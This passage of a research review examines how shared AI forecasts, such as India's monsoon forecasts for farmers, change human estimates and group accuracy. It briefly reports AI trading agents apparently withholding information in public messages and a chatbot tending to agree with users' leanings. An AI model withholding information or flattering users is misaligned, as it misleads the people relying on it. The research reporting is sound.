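The example assumes that the farmers' errors were independent, which makes their unaided average look better than it usually would be. In practice, neighbours hear the same rumours and remember the same bad seasons, and farmers' expectations in Telangana varied more between villages than within them. With the numbers used here, the forecast improves the group average as well as each farmer's estimate if the average's error variance would otherwise be above 0.67. This is true of any group of five or fewer, and of the 100 farmers if the correlation between their unaided errors is above about 0.16. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*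 (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, so the forecast could improve or worsen the average of a real group this size.

### How a common forecast differs from a cascade

Economists have long studied how groups lose private information when people copy each other. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyse people who face the same decision one after another and see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Once enough of those choices agree, the next person does best to copy them whatever her own evidence suggests. Her choice then reveals nothing about her evidence, so the person after her is in the same position and copies too, a pattern called an information cascade.

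In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) chose one of two urns at random. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", while urn B held one "a" and two "b". Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought had been chosen. If the first two people say A and the third draws a "b", the announcements suggest that the first two both drew "a". Each "a" doubles the odds of urn A and her "b" halves them, so the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of A. She should therefore ignore her own ball and say A. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early announcements made them possible.

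If everyone reasons perfectly and follows her own ball when the evidence is balanced, a long line of people will end up in a cascade on the wrong urn 20% of the time. If 100 people had instead shown each other their balls, they would almost certainly have identified the urn.

A shared forecast is usually less dangerous than a cascade, because a cascade may depend on the evidence of the first two people, while a weather forecast may use decades of data. A farmer who moves part of the way to a forecast also gives a final estimate that still reflects her own evidence, which an announcement of "A" does not. That evidence can be hidden if others see only whether she sows. Two farmers who put the chance of timely rain at 65% and 90% may both sow, and their neighbours cannot tell which of them was more confident.

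A common forecast is riskier in other ways. An error in a national forecast reaches every village at once, whereas cascades that start in different villages can go wrong in different directions. Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that a small piece of public news can be enough to end a cascade, because people know it may depend on very little evidence. People have good reason to keep relying on a forecast with a strong record, so they may be slower to abandon it in the season when it fails.

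### When people want to match each other

People sometimes want both to get the right answer and to do what others do. An investor who plans to sell next week cares what other investors will think by then. A farmer may want to sow when her neighbours do, because birds will then spread over many fields instead of stripping hers.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled how this changes the use of a public forecast. Each person aims at a mixture of the truth and the average action of everybody else, with weight 1 − *r* on the truth and *r* on the others. Because everyone has seen the forecast, it helps her predict what they will do, so it gets more weight than its accuracy justifies:

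weight on the forecast = *α* / (*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*)

Here *α* and *β* are the precisions (1 divided by the error variance) of the forecast and of her private information. If *r* is 0, the formula gives the usual weight, which is 0.8 for the 100 farmers. If the farmers care three times as much about matching each other as about being right, *r* is 0.75 and the weight rises to 0.94.

This extra weight can make people less accurate than they would be without the forecast. Suppose private estimates have an error variance of 4 and a poor forecast has one of 16. A person who cares only about the truth gives the forecast a weight of 0.2, and her error variance falls from 4 to 3.2. With *r* at 0.75, she gives it a weight of 0.5, and her error variance rises from 4 to 0.5² × 16 + 0.5² × 4 = 5. In Morris and Shin's model, one person's gain from matching others is somebody else's loss, so the group's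 total welfare depends only on accuracy and would be higher without the forecast.

Svensson (2006) replied that such harm is unlikely. A small improvement in a forecast can make people less accurate only if the forecast's error variance is more than eight times that of their private information. A forecast at least as accurate as people's private information always leaves them better off than no forecast would. Svensson was defending central banks that publish their economic forecasts, but the argument applies equally to a good AI forecast. The forecast in the 100-person example is four times as precise as each farmer's own estimate, so even with *r* at 0.75 it cuts each farmer's error variance from 4 to 0.9.

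The farmers also differ from the people in the model if sowing together reduces the total damage from birds, because matching then benefits everyone. But Svensson's reply concerns the accuracy of individuals, so it doesn't address the problem of the irrigation official, whose average becomes less accurate as farmers give more weight to a common source.

### What happens when people see each other's forecasts

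Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared individual and group accuracy on Estimize, a website where professionals, students and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Before forecasting, users could look at a page showing what others had predicted. Across 2,147 earnings announcements, those who looked were about 0.7 cents more accurate than those who didn't. But the average forecast was about 3.8 cents less accurate if everyone had looked than if nobody had, which is a large difference given that the median error was three cents.

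Users who chose to look may have been those with little information of their own, so Da and Huang worked with the website in 2015 to hide other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people. These "blind" users could still see past earnings and the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything. They then compared the two groups on the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs.

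Users who could see other forecasts were individually about 0.2 cents more accurate, and the standard deviation of their forecasts was 11% smaller. Yet the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the true earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. This matches the pattern in the 100-person example, but the evidence is weaker than Da and Huang suggest. They report a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 of getting such a result by chance, but a fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 about 2% of the time.

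In a pilot for the experiment, blind users could revise their forecasts after seeing everyone else's. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten of the 13 companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But nine of the ten improvements were half a cent or less, and the original average was almost three cents worse for the drug company Gilead. Over all 13 companies, both averages had a mean error of 22.9 cents, so hiding other people's forecasts did not improve accuracy overall.

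Estimize nevertheless found the results convincing and began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone in November 2015. In the following year, its average forecast beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the same companies before the experiment. The change probably helped, although the website and its users may have changed in other ways too.

Da and Huang also found that users gave their own information more weight than its accuracy justified. This overconfidence hurts the individual but can help the group, as a weight of 0.3 does in the table.

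The best-known laboratory experiment on this subject is reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In the experiment, 144 participants answered the same factual questions five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw all the answers, and some saw neither. People who saw the average or all the answers grew more confident and their answers became more alike, but their collective error did not fall.

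Farrell (2011) replied that the focus on the group had obscured how individuals in the experiment had become more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, then showed that the group can become more accurate too. When people exchanged estimates in a network where nobody was especially prominent, their average improved even as their answers became more alike. One reason is that people with worse estimates tended to revise them more, which pulled the average towards the better estimates. When everyone could see one central person's estimate, it dominated the average, which was then more likely to get worse.

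A shared forecast is in the same position as that central person, since everyone sees it and their beliefs don't change it. But it may be far more accurate than any member of the group. Its effect on the group's average therefore depends on how accurate it is compared with the average the group would have reached without it, as the threshold of 0.67 in the farmers' example shows.

### How much private information reaches a market price

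Trading brings private information into market prices, but only part of it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports that Page and Siemroth (2021) analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices included almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. If this also holds outside the laboratory, a market in which everyone has the same AI forecast will reflect almost all of that forecast, including its errors, but only part of what traders know privately.

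Galanis tested whether AI agents do better when they trade on private clues themselves. Three agents traded a contract that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. Each had only some of the clues, but together the clues revealed the answer. If the agents used each other's trades to work out what the others knew, the market probability of the correct answer would end up near 1.

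In 1,772 markets with eight language models, accuracy fell as the agents had to reason more about each other. The median market probability for the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in a harder one, and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than chance. The hardest version resembles a puzzle in which people can see whether others' faces are dirty but must work out from what the others do whether their own is dirty. It takes more than two steps of reasoning about what others know, and most people also fail in similar experiments when they need that many steps.

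More capable models from early 2026 did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they were less often confidently wrong and more often stayed near 0.5. Models released since then are more capable and may do better still. Letting the agents post public messages did not improve the result. In 99% of markets, the agents' public messages were on average much shorter than their private notes, and Galanis interprets this as withholding information.

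Suppose that farmers' AI assistants traded on a market for the date of the rains. These results suggest that the price would reflect local knowledge if one farmer's observation pointed clearly to an earlier or later date. The price might not reflect an observation that was informative only when combined with what several other farmers knew.

### Direct evidence on AI advice

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI advice makes people's beliefs alike, and even less on whether it makes them share errors. A few studies come close to testing these questions, and their results differ.

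*Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) reports the finding closest to the 100-person example. In the experiments, people who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but they gave more similar answers and contributed less "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI doesn't. The researchers then used these data to simulate groups, rather than having real groups make decisions together. Simulated groups with AI advice did far worse than those without it, but groups did well when each member received personalised advice instead.

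Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran the broadest experiment. They gave 1,510 Americans a selection from 30 decisions, such as forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill or choosing how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which of two ways they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI for about three minutes before deciding, while others decided without it. The AI tended to agree with people, and 62% of its arguments supported the way they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that such an AI would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

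Chatting with the AI brought the two sides closer together. Without the AI, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. At least some of this convergence was towards the truth, because the chat also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers instructed the AI to be even more supportive of people's leanings, the gap was about the same as without a chat.

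A smaller gap between the two sides' averages does not show that people became more alike, because people within each side could have become more different from one another. Conlon and Schwardmann also did not report whether people who had used the AI made more similar mistakes. In most of the tasks, everyone had the same description of the problem, so participants brought few private facts that the AI could have displaced. Some brought different preferences, such as how generous they wanted to be, and decisions based on those preferences have no single correct answer on which people should converge.

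In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 participants forecast six quantities, including the number of commercial flights on a given day, with help from a language model. Those who used GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than those who used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The researchers had predicted that anchoring on the same AI would make the group's combined forecast less accurate, but they did not consistently find this. One possible reason is that people held separate conversations with the model and may have received different numbers from it. Their own errors may also have been similar to begin with, in which case a good shared forecast can improve the group's average as well as individual forecasts.

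AI advice can also change how sure people are. In a fact-checking task in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's beliefs clustered more at the two ends of the scale after they saw the AI's answer. Greater certainty narrows the spread of beliefs if everyone moves to the same end, but widens it if some people move to one end and some to the other.

Consulting different AI systems may not do much to keep people's errors independent. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation comes from the unpredictability of yes-or-no outcomes, as in Byun and Wilder's comparison of people and models. The models are also now out of date. Still, a farmer who asks three chatbots should not treat their matching answers as three independent opinions.

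Spiro then examined whether such errors had spread to people on the forecasting platform Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' predictions, but this was because both were moving towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for that, the models had no detectable influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it cannot rule out a real one. It also used the crowd's forecasts from February 2023, when few people could have relied much on ChatGPT, and compared them with those of models released later. The crowd forecast is a single number for each question, so it cannot show whether individual forecasters had become more alike.

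Researchers could learn more by analysing experiments that ask people for an estimate both before and after AI advice, such as the forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026). They could easily calculate the spread between participants' estimates and, if the game includes many events with known outcomes, the correlation of their errors. An experiment would also have to give each participant different private information to show whether such information still affects people's estimates after they see the advice.

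Researchers could already use Burlig and colleagues' data from Telangana to test whether a shared forecast makes neighbouring farmers' expectations more alike, by comparing villages with and without the forecast. They could not test whether farmers also come to share the forecast's errors, because the trial covered only one season and the forecast was right that season.

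## Telling people what the forecast contains

People can combine a forecast with their own knowledge more easily if they know which facts the forecast already uses. In the second experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, 521 participants predicted product demand with the help of an algorithm that used feature A but not feature B. Some read one extra sentence stating that the algorithm used only feature A. This feature transparency reduced their prediction error by 25%. It also led them to vary the algorithm's weight more from case to case, giving it less when B mattered and more when B didn't. A sentence about the size of the algorithm's training data did not help.

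The amount of training data gives some indication of how good an algorithm is in general. Someone who learns it may trust every forecast more, but it gives her no reason to trust one forecast more than another. The participant in the earlier table who moved halfway to the forecast each time ended 25 units too low on the product where B was large and 12.5 too high on the product where B was zero. If she raises her weight on the algorithm from 0.5 to 0.7 because of the training data, she will be only 7.5 too high on the second product but 45 too low on the first.

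Once she knows that the algorithm uses only A, she can start from its forecast and adjust it only for B. She still has to judge how large the effect of B is, which may be one reason the error fell by only a quarter.

The sentence worked in a task where the algorithm used all of one feature and none of the other. Most evidence isn't divided that clearly. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also knew what their AI used, yet they appear to have counted shared evidence twice. A farmer who learns that a forecast uses air pressure and satellite images may conclude that it ignores the evening wind, although the pressure readings capture part of the same pattern. It would help her more to know how much the wind adds to the forecast, but somebody would have to collect the records to work that out.

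Transparency can also make people less willing to use good advice. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues compared algorithms of different complexity and found that people used the advice less when transparency made the algorithm seem too simple. For example, a manager who learns that her software only extrapolates past sales may stop trusting it, even for the many products whose past sales predict future sales well.

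### Why India's farmers received probabilities

Aitken and colleagues developed the forecasts that India's agriculture ministry sent out in 2025. They began from the fact that no ministry can learn the circumstances of 38 million farmers and work out the best sowing date for each, so the forecast has to help farmers decide for themselves.

A calibrated probability helps people weigh a forecast against their own circumstances better than a plain prediction does. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start. A farmer who depends entirely on her crop may find this too risky and wait, while a neighbour with a secure income outside farming may sow. If they learn only that the true start is not expected in the next two weeks, neither can tell how big the risk is. Aitken and colleagues prove that, on average, a farmer never does worse with a calibrated probability than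 with a yes-or-no message derived from it, because she can always turn the probability into a yes or no herself.

She also needs the probability so that she can combine it with her own evidence. A message that the rains will probably begin next week could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. If she has seen a sign of dry weather that halves the odds, a 55% chance falls to 38% and a 95% chance only to 90%. She might reasonably wait in the first case and sow in the second, but the message would be the same. She can learn even less from an instruction to sow, because it combines the forecast with somebody's guess about her costs.

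A 2024 pilot had used a simpler format. According to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, about 850,000 farmers in Telangana received a nine-day range for the start of the monsoon, 40 days in advance. A range shows that the date is uncertain, but farmers also need to know how likely the rains are to begin within it. In phone surveys, 90% of farmers in the wider pilot, most of whom had received forecasts of total rainfall, found the information useful for planting decisions. The surveys do not show whether probabilities would have led to better decisions.

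The 2025 forecasts gave the chance that the rains would begin in each of the next four weeks, and the ministry sent an update every week. Aitken and colleagues chose a definition of "begin" that matters for crops, the first day of a five-day wet spell that is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next 30 days. They counted only rain that came after the monsoon had reached Kerala, because farmers in focus groups generally did not regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon.

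### Including what farmers already know

Forecasters usually judge a new forecast against historical records, such as the typical date the rains start. This can make the forecast look more useful to farmers than it is, because they also know whether the rains have already started.

Aitken and colleagues give an example from a region at about the latitude of Telangana. The rains began in the week after 26 June in 9% of all past years, so fixed historical records give a 9% chance that they will begin that week, even if they have not begun by 26 June. A farmer who can see that they haven't begun should leave out the many years in which they had already begun by that date. The remaining years make up about 21% of the total, so the chance that her rains will begin that week is 9 / 21, or roughly 42%.

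Aitken and colleagues built this reasoning into a statistical model that updates the historical record as the season goes on. The model served as a baseline for what a well-informed farmer would believe without any forecast, and they argue that nobody should send out a forecast that cannot beat it. They also included the model in the final forecast to protect farmers who take a forecast at face value.

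The AI models alone did not meet this standard beyond about a week ahead. The team had first tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoon seasons, and Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS did best. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in detail. But NeuralGCM's probabilities were overconfident, and even after the researchers corrected them, the updated historical record did better on some measures at longer range.

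They therefore blended all three sources with a formula that gives each more weight where it is more informative. For example, an AI prediction of a wet week counts for more at a time of year when rain usually lasts, and for less when a dry spell often follows. The formula also corrects for overlap between the AI models and the historical record, which would otherwise make the blend overconfident.

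The table shows how much the blend improved on the two baselines. The Brier score is the squared error of the probabilities. The ranked probability score is similar but penalises a forecast less for being wrong by one week than by three.

| Period and range | Measure | Compared with | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | Brier score | Updated record | about 15% |
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | Brier score | Fixed record | about 25% |
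| 2000–2024, up to four weeks ahead | Brier score | Fixed record | 5–10% |
| 2000–2024, up to four weeks ahead | Ranked probability score | Fixed record | 20–25% |
| 2025, up to four weeks ahead | Both scores | Fixed record | about 20% |

The first row is the best guide to what the forecast adds to a farmer's own knowledge. This advantage shrinks at longer lead times, though some of it remains at four weeks. The updated record is a demanding baseline because it draws on 124 years of rain-gauge data and is updated without error. Neighbours in Telangana, by contrast, expected the monsoon to arrive on dates weeks apart, so many real farmers could gain more than 15% from the forecast.

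Some of the years from 2000 to 2024 were also in the AI models' training data, which could make the blend look more accurate than it is. In 1965–1978, before the training data began, the blend still beat the updated record up to three weeks ahead, but by a smaller margin. The 2025 result comes from forecasts that the team published before the outcome was known, but it covers only one season, in which the monsoon stalled and the fixed record did unusually badly.

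The researchers also tried averaging the sources with fixed weights, a statistical version of naive advice weighting. From 2000 to 2024, no fixed weights, even ones chosen with hindsight, matched the blend on any of three measures. From 1965 to 1978, the best fixed average did slightly better than the blend on one measure.

Farmers sometimes still had information that the forecast lacked. In seven of the 28 areas that received it, the rains had begun, by the crop definition, before the first message went out. In another five, farmers received one message one to three days after the rains began. The messages continued because the India Meteorological Department, which uses a different definition, had not yet declared the monsoon's arrival over at least half of the area. A farmer who saw steady rain had good reason to overrule such a message, though she could not yet know whether a long dry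 spell would follow.

### The danger of counting the dry weeks twice

Including common local knowledge in a forecast protects people who take the forecast at face value, but it creates a new danger for those who adjust it themselves. A farmer who sees 42% may think that the rains are late and must therefore come soon, and raise the figure even though the forecast has already been raised for that reason.

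Updating from 9% to 42% multiplies the odds by about 7.3. If she applies the same evidence a second time, she reaches 84%.

| What the farmer does | Forecast from fixed records | Forecast that includes the dry weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the forecast at face value | 9% | 42% |
| Adjusts it for the dry weeks so far | 42% | 84% |

The right answer is 42%, so each forecast suits one kind of farmer and misleads the other. Few farmers would adjust all the way from 42% to 84%, since that takes a calculation, but even a partial adjustment could persuade someone to sow too early.

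Aitken and colleagues' proof that no farmer will be worse off on average covers people who take the forecast at face value and people who combine evidence perfectly. It does not cover people who overlook the overlap between the forecast and what they already know, as the radiologists seem to have done. A farmer who averages the forecast with her own estimate is safer in this example, because if she has already worked out 42% and then receives a forecast of 42%, the average is still 42%. The risk is greater for people who start from the forecast and adjust it, which is otherwise the better way to use private information. Anyone who teaches people to adjust a forecast should therefore also tell them what it includes.

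The message needs to specify which local knowledge the forecast includes. If it says only that the forecast "includes local knowledge", a farmer may also discard information that only she has. Suppose she has seen a change in the wind that doubles the odds of rain, and the forecast does not reflect it. She should then raise the forecast's 42% to 59%. A message could read: "We have already allowed for the fact that the rains have not started. We have not used what you see in your own field." This tells her that she should not adjust again for the dry weeks but can still adjust for the wind.

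None of the published accounts of the Indian programme reports a test of such wording. Precision Development (2025), which led the message design, describes several rounds of testing with farmers to make the messages easy to understand and act on. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) adds that the team used focus groups and A/B tests, in which different groups receive different versions of a message. It gives no results and says this work was meant to improve comprehension, which would not necessarily stop a farmer from counting the dry weeks twice.

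A short explanation might help, because "the rains have not started" is a single fact, much like feature A, and one sentence about feature A was enough to improve predictions. A test would be cheap, since sending the 2025 forecasts by text and WhatsApp cost less than half a cent per farmer. Researchers could add the explanation to half of the messages and then ask farmers to spread ten beans over the coming weeks, as Burlig and colleagues did. The explanation would have worked if only the farmers who did not receive it put more beans on the next week than the forecast justified. The researchers should also check whether farmers with a useful private sign still moved their beans in response to it.

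### Whether people understand the odds

Probabilities help only people who understand them. Aitken and colleagues cautiously conclude that people can interpret probabilities, but that how well they do so depends on the wording and the context. They cite a systematic review of research on weather communication, as well as studies of farmers in Zimbabwe and herders in Ethiopia and Kenya.

People can misunderstand a forecast's wording. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. Most people in New York chose the right answer, that it rains on three out of ten days with such a forecast. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, people preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by the interpretation that it would rain over 30% of the area.

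The second misreading would be easy to make in India, where each forecast covered an area about 200 kilometres across. A farmer might take a 42% chance to mean that the rains will reach 42% of the district, and decide that her village is always among the first to get rain. Explaining what the number means would make this less likely. For example, a message could state that the rains begin in the following week about 42 out of every 100 times the forecast gives this figure.

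Indian farmers seem willing to use such numbers. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* reports that they liked knowing the odds that a forecast would be correct. The coffee farmers in Surendra and colleagues' games could also use stated odds to choose between two villages, but they could have done this by picking the larger number without knowing what either number meant.

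Some farmers may find a picture or a voice note easier to understand than a percentage in a text message. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes a service that sends AI monsoon forecasts over WhatsApp as local-language text, voice notes and images. An image could show a 40% chance as four coloured beans out of ten, a format that Telangana farmers have already used to express their own expectations.

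### Choosing which facts to show

An AI forecast may use thousands of inputs, too many to list. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that picks out a few important facts about each case instead of giving a prediction. The person then makes her own judgement, using those facts and any private information she has. She can also check the facts because they come straight from the records, whereas a summary written by a language model is harder to check.

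Suppose a product can have any of ten selling points, each of which adds 10 units to its sales. Each is present in a fifth of products, so the average product sells 20 units. A manager has time to look at two selling points, and her product has three, so it will sell 30 units. If the algorithm always shows her the same two and her product lacks both, she will expect the other eight to add an average of 2 units each, for a total of 16. If it shows her one selling point that her product has, she will expect 10 + 9 × 2 = 28, which is close to the actual 30.

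Showing her two selling points that the product has would make her estimate worse. She would expect 20 + 8 × 2 = 36, because she assumes the other eight are as likely to be present as usual. Guo and Spiess call such a person naive, since she ignores why the algorithm chose those facts. A sophisticated person would realise that it had picked selling points the product has, and that the rest are therefore less likely to be present. If she knew the algorithm always shows two when it can, she would expect about 28.

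Guo and Spiess recommend designing methods for naive people. Finding the best facts to show a sophisticated person can take an impractical amount of computing, and a method that is ideal for sophisticated people can do very badly with naive ones. Methods designed for naive people are much easier to compute and can work well for both groups.

They tested the idea in a simulation with about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced the loss from wrong beliefs by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It even did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price.

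The simulation had no human participants, and the last result may not apply to forecasting. In the basic model, the algorithm has access to everything about a case, including whatever the person is trying to estimate, so it can leave out true facts that would mislead her. A weather model doesn't have access to the date the rains will begin, so it can't identify with certainty which facts would mislead a farmer this year.

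An algorithm that chooses what to show should also account for what the person already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* offers a way to do this when an AI does give a prediction. It adapts SHAP, a common method of explaining AI predictions by calculating how far each input pushed them up or down, into a version called ILIV-SHAP. ILIV-SHAP instead calculates how much each input contributed to the part of the prediction that would improve on people's own judgement.

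In the earlier example, the radiologist and the AI had both detected a shadow, but only the AI had detected the texture that should lower her estimate from 50% to 33%. An ordinary explanation would show her that the shadow raised the AI's prediction, which might encourage her to count the shadow again. The new kind would direct her to the texture instead. Moving from 50% to 33% would reduce her expected squared error by (0.50 − 0.33)², or about 0.03, and all of that improvement would come from the texture.

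The researchers tested their method by assigning online participants to different AI models and explanations. AI help improved people's decisions more when the model had more information that their own judgements lacked. Participants who saw both the ordinary and the new explanation also reduced their errors more, relative to people working without AI, than those who saw only the ordinary one or no explanation. This supports adding the new explanation to the ordinary one, but does not show how well the new one would work alone.

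The method needs records of many past cases, including people's own decisions and the outcomes, to calculate what an AI adds. These records can show which evidence radiologists usually use, such as a visible shadow. They don't include what one patient told his radiologist this morning, so she would still have to judge how far that should change the AI's prediction.

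## Collecting local knowledge separately from the forecast

People who receive a forecast still have to combine it with what they know, even when it is clearly explained, and they often do this badly. An organisation can instead ask them only for their knowledge and use a formula to combine it with the forecast. How well this works depends largely on what the organisation asks and when.

### Asking for an adjustment

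In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed asking people how much to adjust a model's forecast for what they alone know. They called this the private information adjustment, and its purpose is to reduce the harm from random error in people's judgements. Suppose that a model predicts 200 sales of a product, and that a manager has heard of a new customer who will buy 50 more. The best forecast is 250. If the company asks for her own forecast, she also has to estimate the product's ordinary sales, which the model does better. She might estimate them at 230 on Monday and 170 on Thursday, and so answer 280 and then 220. Subtracting the model's 200 from these answers would suggest that she knew of 80 extra sales on Monday and 20 on Thursday. If the company instead asks how much to adjust the model's forecast, she answers 50 on both days.

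A consistent error would do less harm. If she always overestimated ordinary sales by 30, the computer could learn to subtract 30 from her answers. It cannot subtract an error that changes every time, so it has to give all her answers less weight, including the useful information in them.

Let *V* be the variance in sales that comes from her private information, and *n* the variance of the random error in her answer. If the model is otherwise right and the computer gives her answer the best possible weight, the squared error that remains is

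*V* × *n* / (*V* + *n*)

When she gives her own forecast, *n* includes her random errors about both ordinary sales and the private information, but when she gives an adjustment, *n* includes only those about the private information. In the table, *V* is 400, which is also the squared error if nobody asks her anything.

| Typical error about ordinary sales | Typical error about private information | Squared error using her own forecast | Squared error using her adjustment |
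|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 10 | 222 | 80 |
| 30 | 10 | 286 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 267 | 200 |

Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in their own models. The advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with people's random error in using public information, shrinks with their random error in using private information, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. The method therefore helps least when people notice something relevant but can't judge how much it should change the forecast, like the farmer who sees the wind change but doesn't know how many days to move the forecast.

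She also has to know what the model already uses. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists double counting, optimism and political interference among the reasons people's adjustments make forecasts worse. A company could reduce the risk of double counting by asking, "The model uses past sales and prices. How many units should we add or subtract for anything else you know?"

People who adjust a forecast themselves can follow the same principle. The intervention that reduced error by 34% in the third experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information. So part of the benefit may come from thinking about the adjustment separately, whoever then combines it with the forecast.

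### Asking before or after the forecast

A forecast may influence people's reports of what they know if they see it first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, and it influenced them more under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls this anchoring, but a weight of about a half is right if the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors. Relying more on the AI under time pressure could also be sensible if haste made the experts' own estimates worse.

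Seeing AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. In the third study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the share of questions on which participants declined to judge fell by about 30 percentage points when they saw AI advice. Their accuracy fell by 17 points, or by 11 when the experimenters raised the stakes. This matters for a company that collects adjustments, because "I have nothing to add" will often be the right answer.

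Experiments have had mixed results on whether people decide better if they form their own view before seeing AI advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. They did best when they received AI advice after an initial diagnosis, and worst with no advice. Those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct from incorrect advice.

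A randomised trial with clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such advantage. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so moving towards its answers carried little risk. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, laboratory teams also made better predictions when advice came early, because they adopted it more readily, but they made less effort to understand the problem together.

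Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In one of their three experiments, participants saw the AI's answer alongside some of the pairs. For other pairs, they first decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. When they had decided first, they followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, but their accuracy was about the same under both procedures. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, the timing of the AI's answer also made no difference to performance in a deepfake detection task.

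These results make sense if an initial judgement mainly makes people more independent of the AI. Independence helps when they know something useful and hurts when the AI is better. But all of these experiments scored the decisions people made after seeing the advice. If a formula makes the final forecast, people's reluctance to change their minds doesn't matter. Asking them first then preserves what they knew, much as Estimize did by hiding other users' forecasts.

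### A second person as the rule

Berger and colleagues tested a rule that needs no formula. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, also judging without AI help, decides between them. Berger and colleagues calculated how this rule would have performed by pairing answers that people had already given without AI help. It did better than giving people AI advice in all ten data sets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, but would have needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

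When the first person was wrong and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who received the AI's advice directly. But when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for those advised directly.

The 47% is worrying when one person holds private information. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI because of something her patient has just told her. A colleague who sees only the file may well side with the AI, and the rule then discards what the first doctor knew. The hospital could avoid this by also giving the colleague the patient's remark, without revealing what the first doctor concluded from it.

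### Testing whether human judgement adds anything

Before a hospital asks its doctors for extra reports, it needs to know whether their judgement would improve the model's predictions. The test that Alur and colleagues published in 2023 compares cases with nearly identical inputs, which are hard to find when the inputs are X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead compare cases that look different but that no available model can usefully tell apart. Their procedure has four steps:

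1. Choose the set of models that the hospital could realistically use.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which none of these models' predictions has more than a weak relationship with the outcome.
3. Check in each group whether the doctors' judgements still predict the outcome.
4. Where they do, fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the doctors' judgements. Elsewhere, ignore them.

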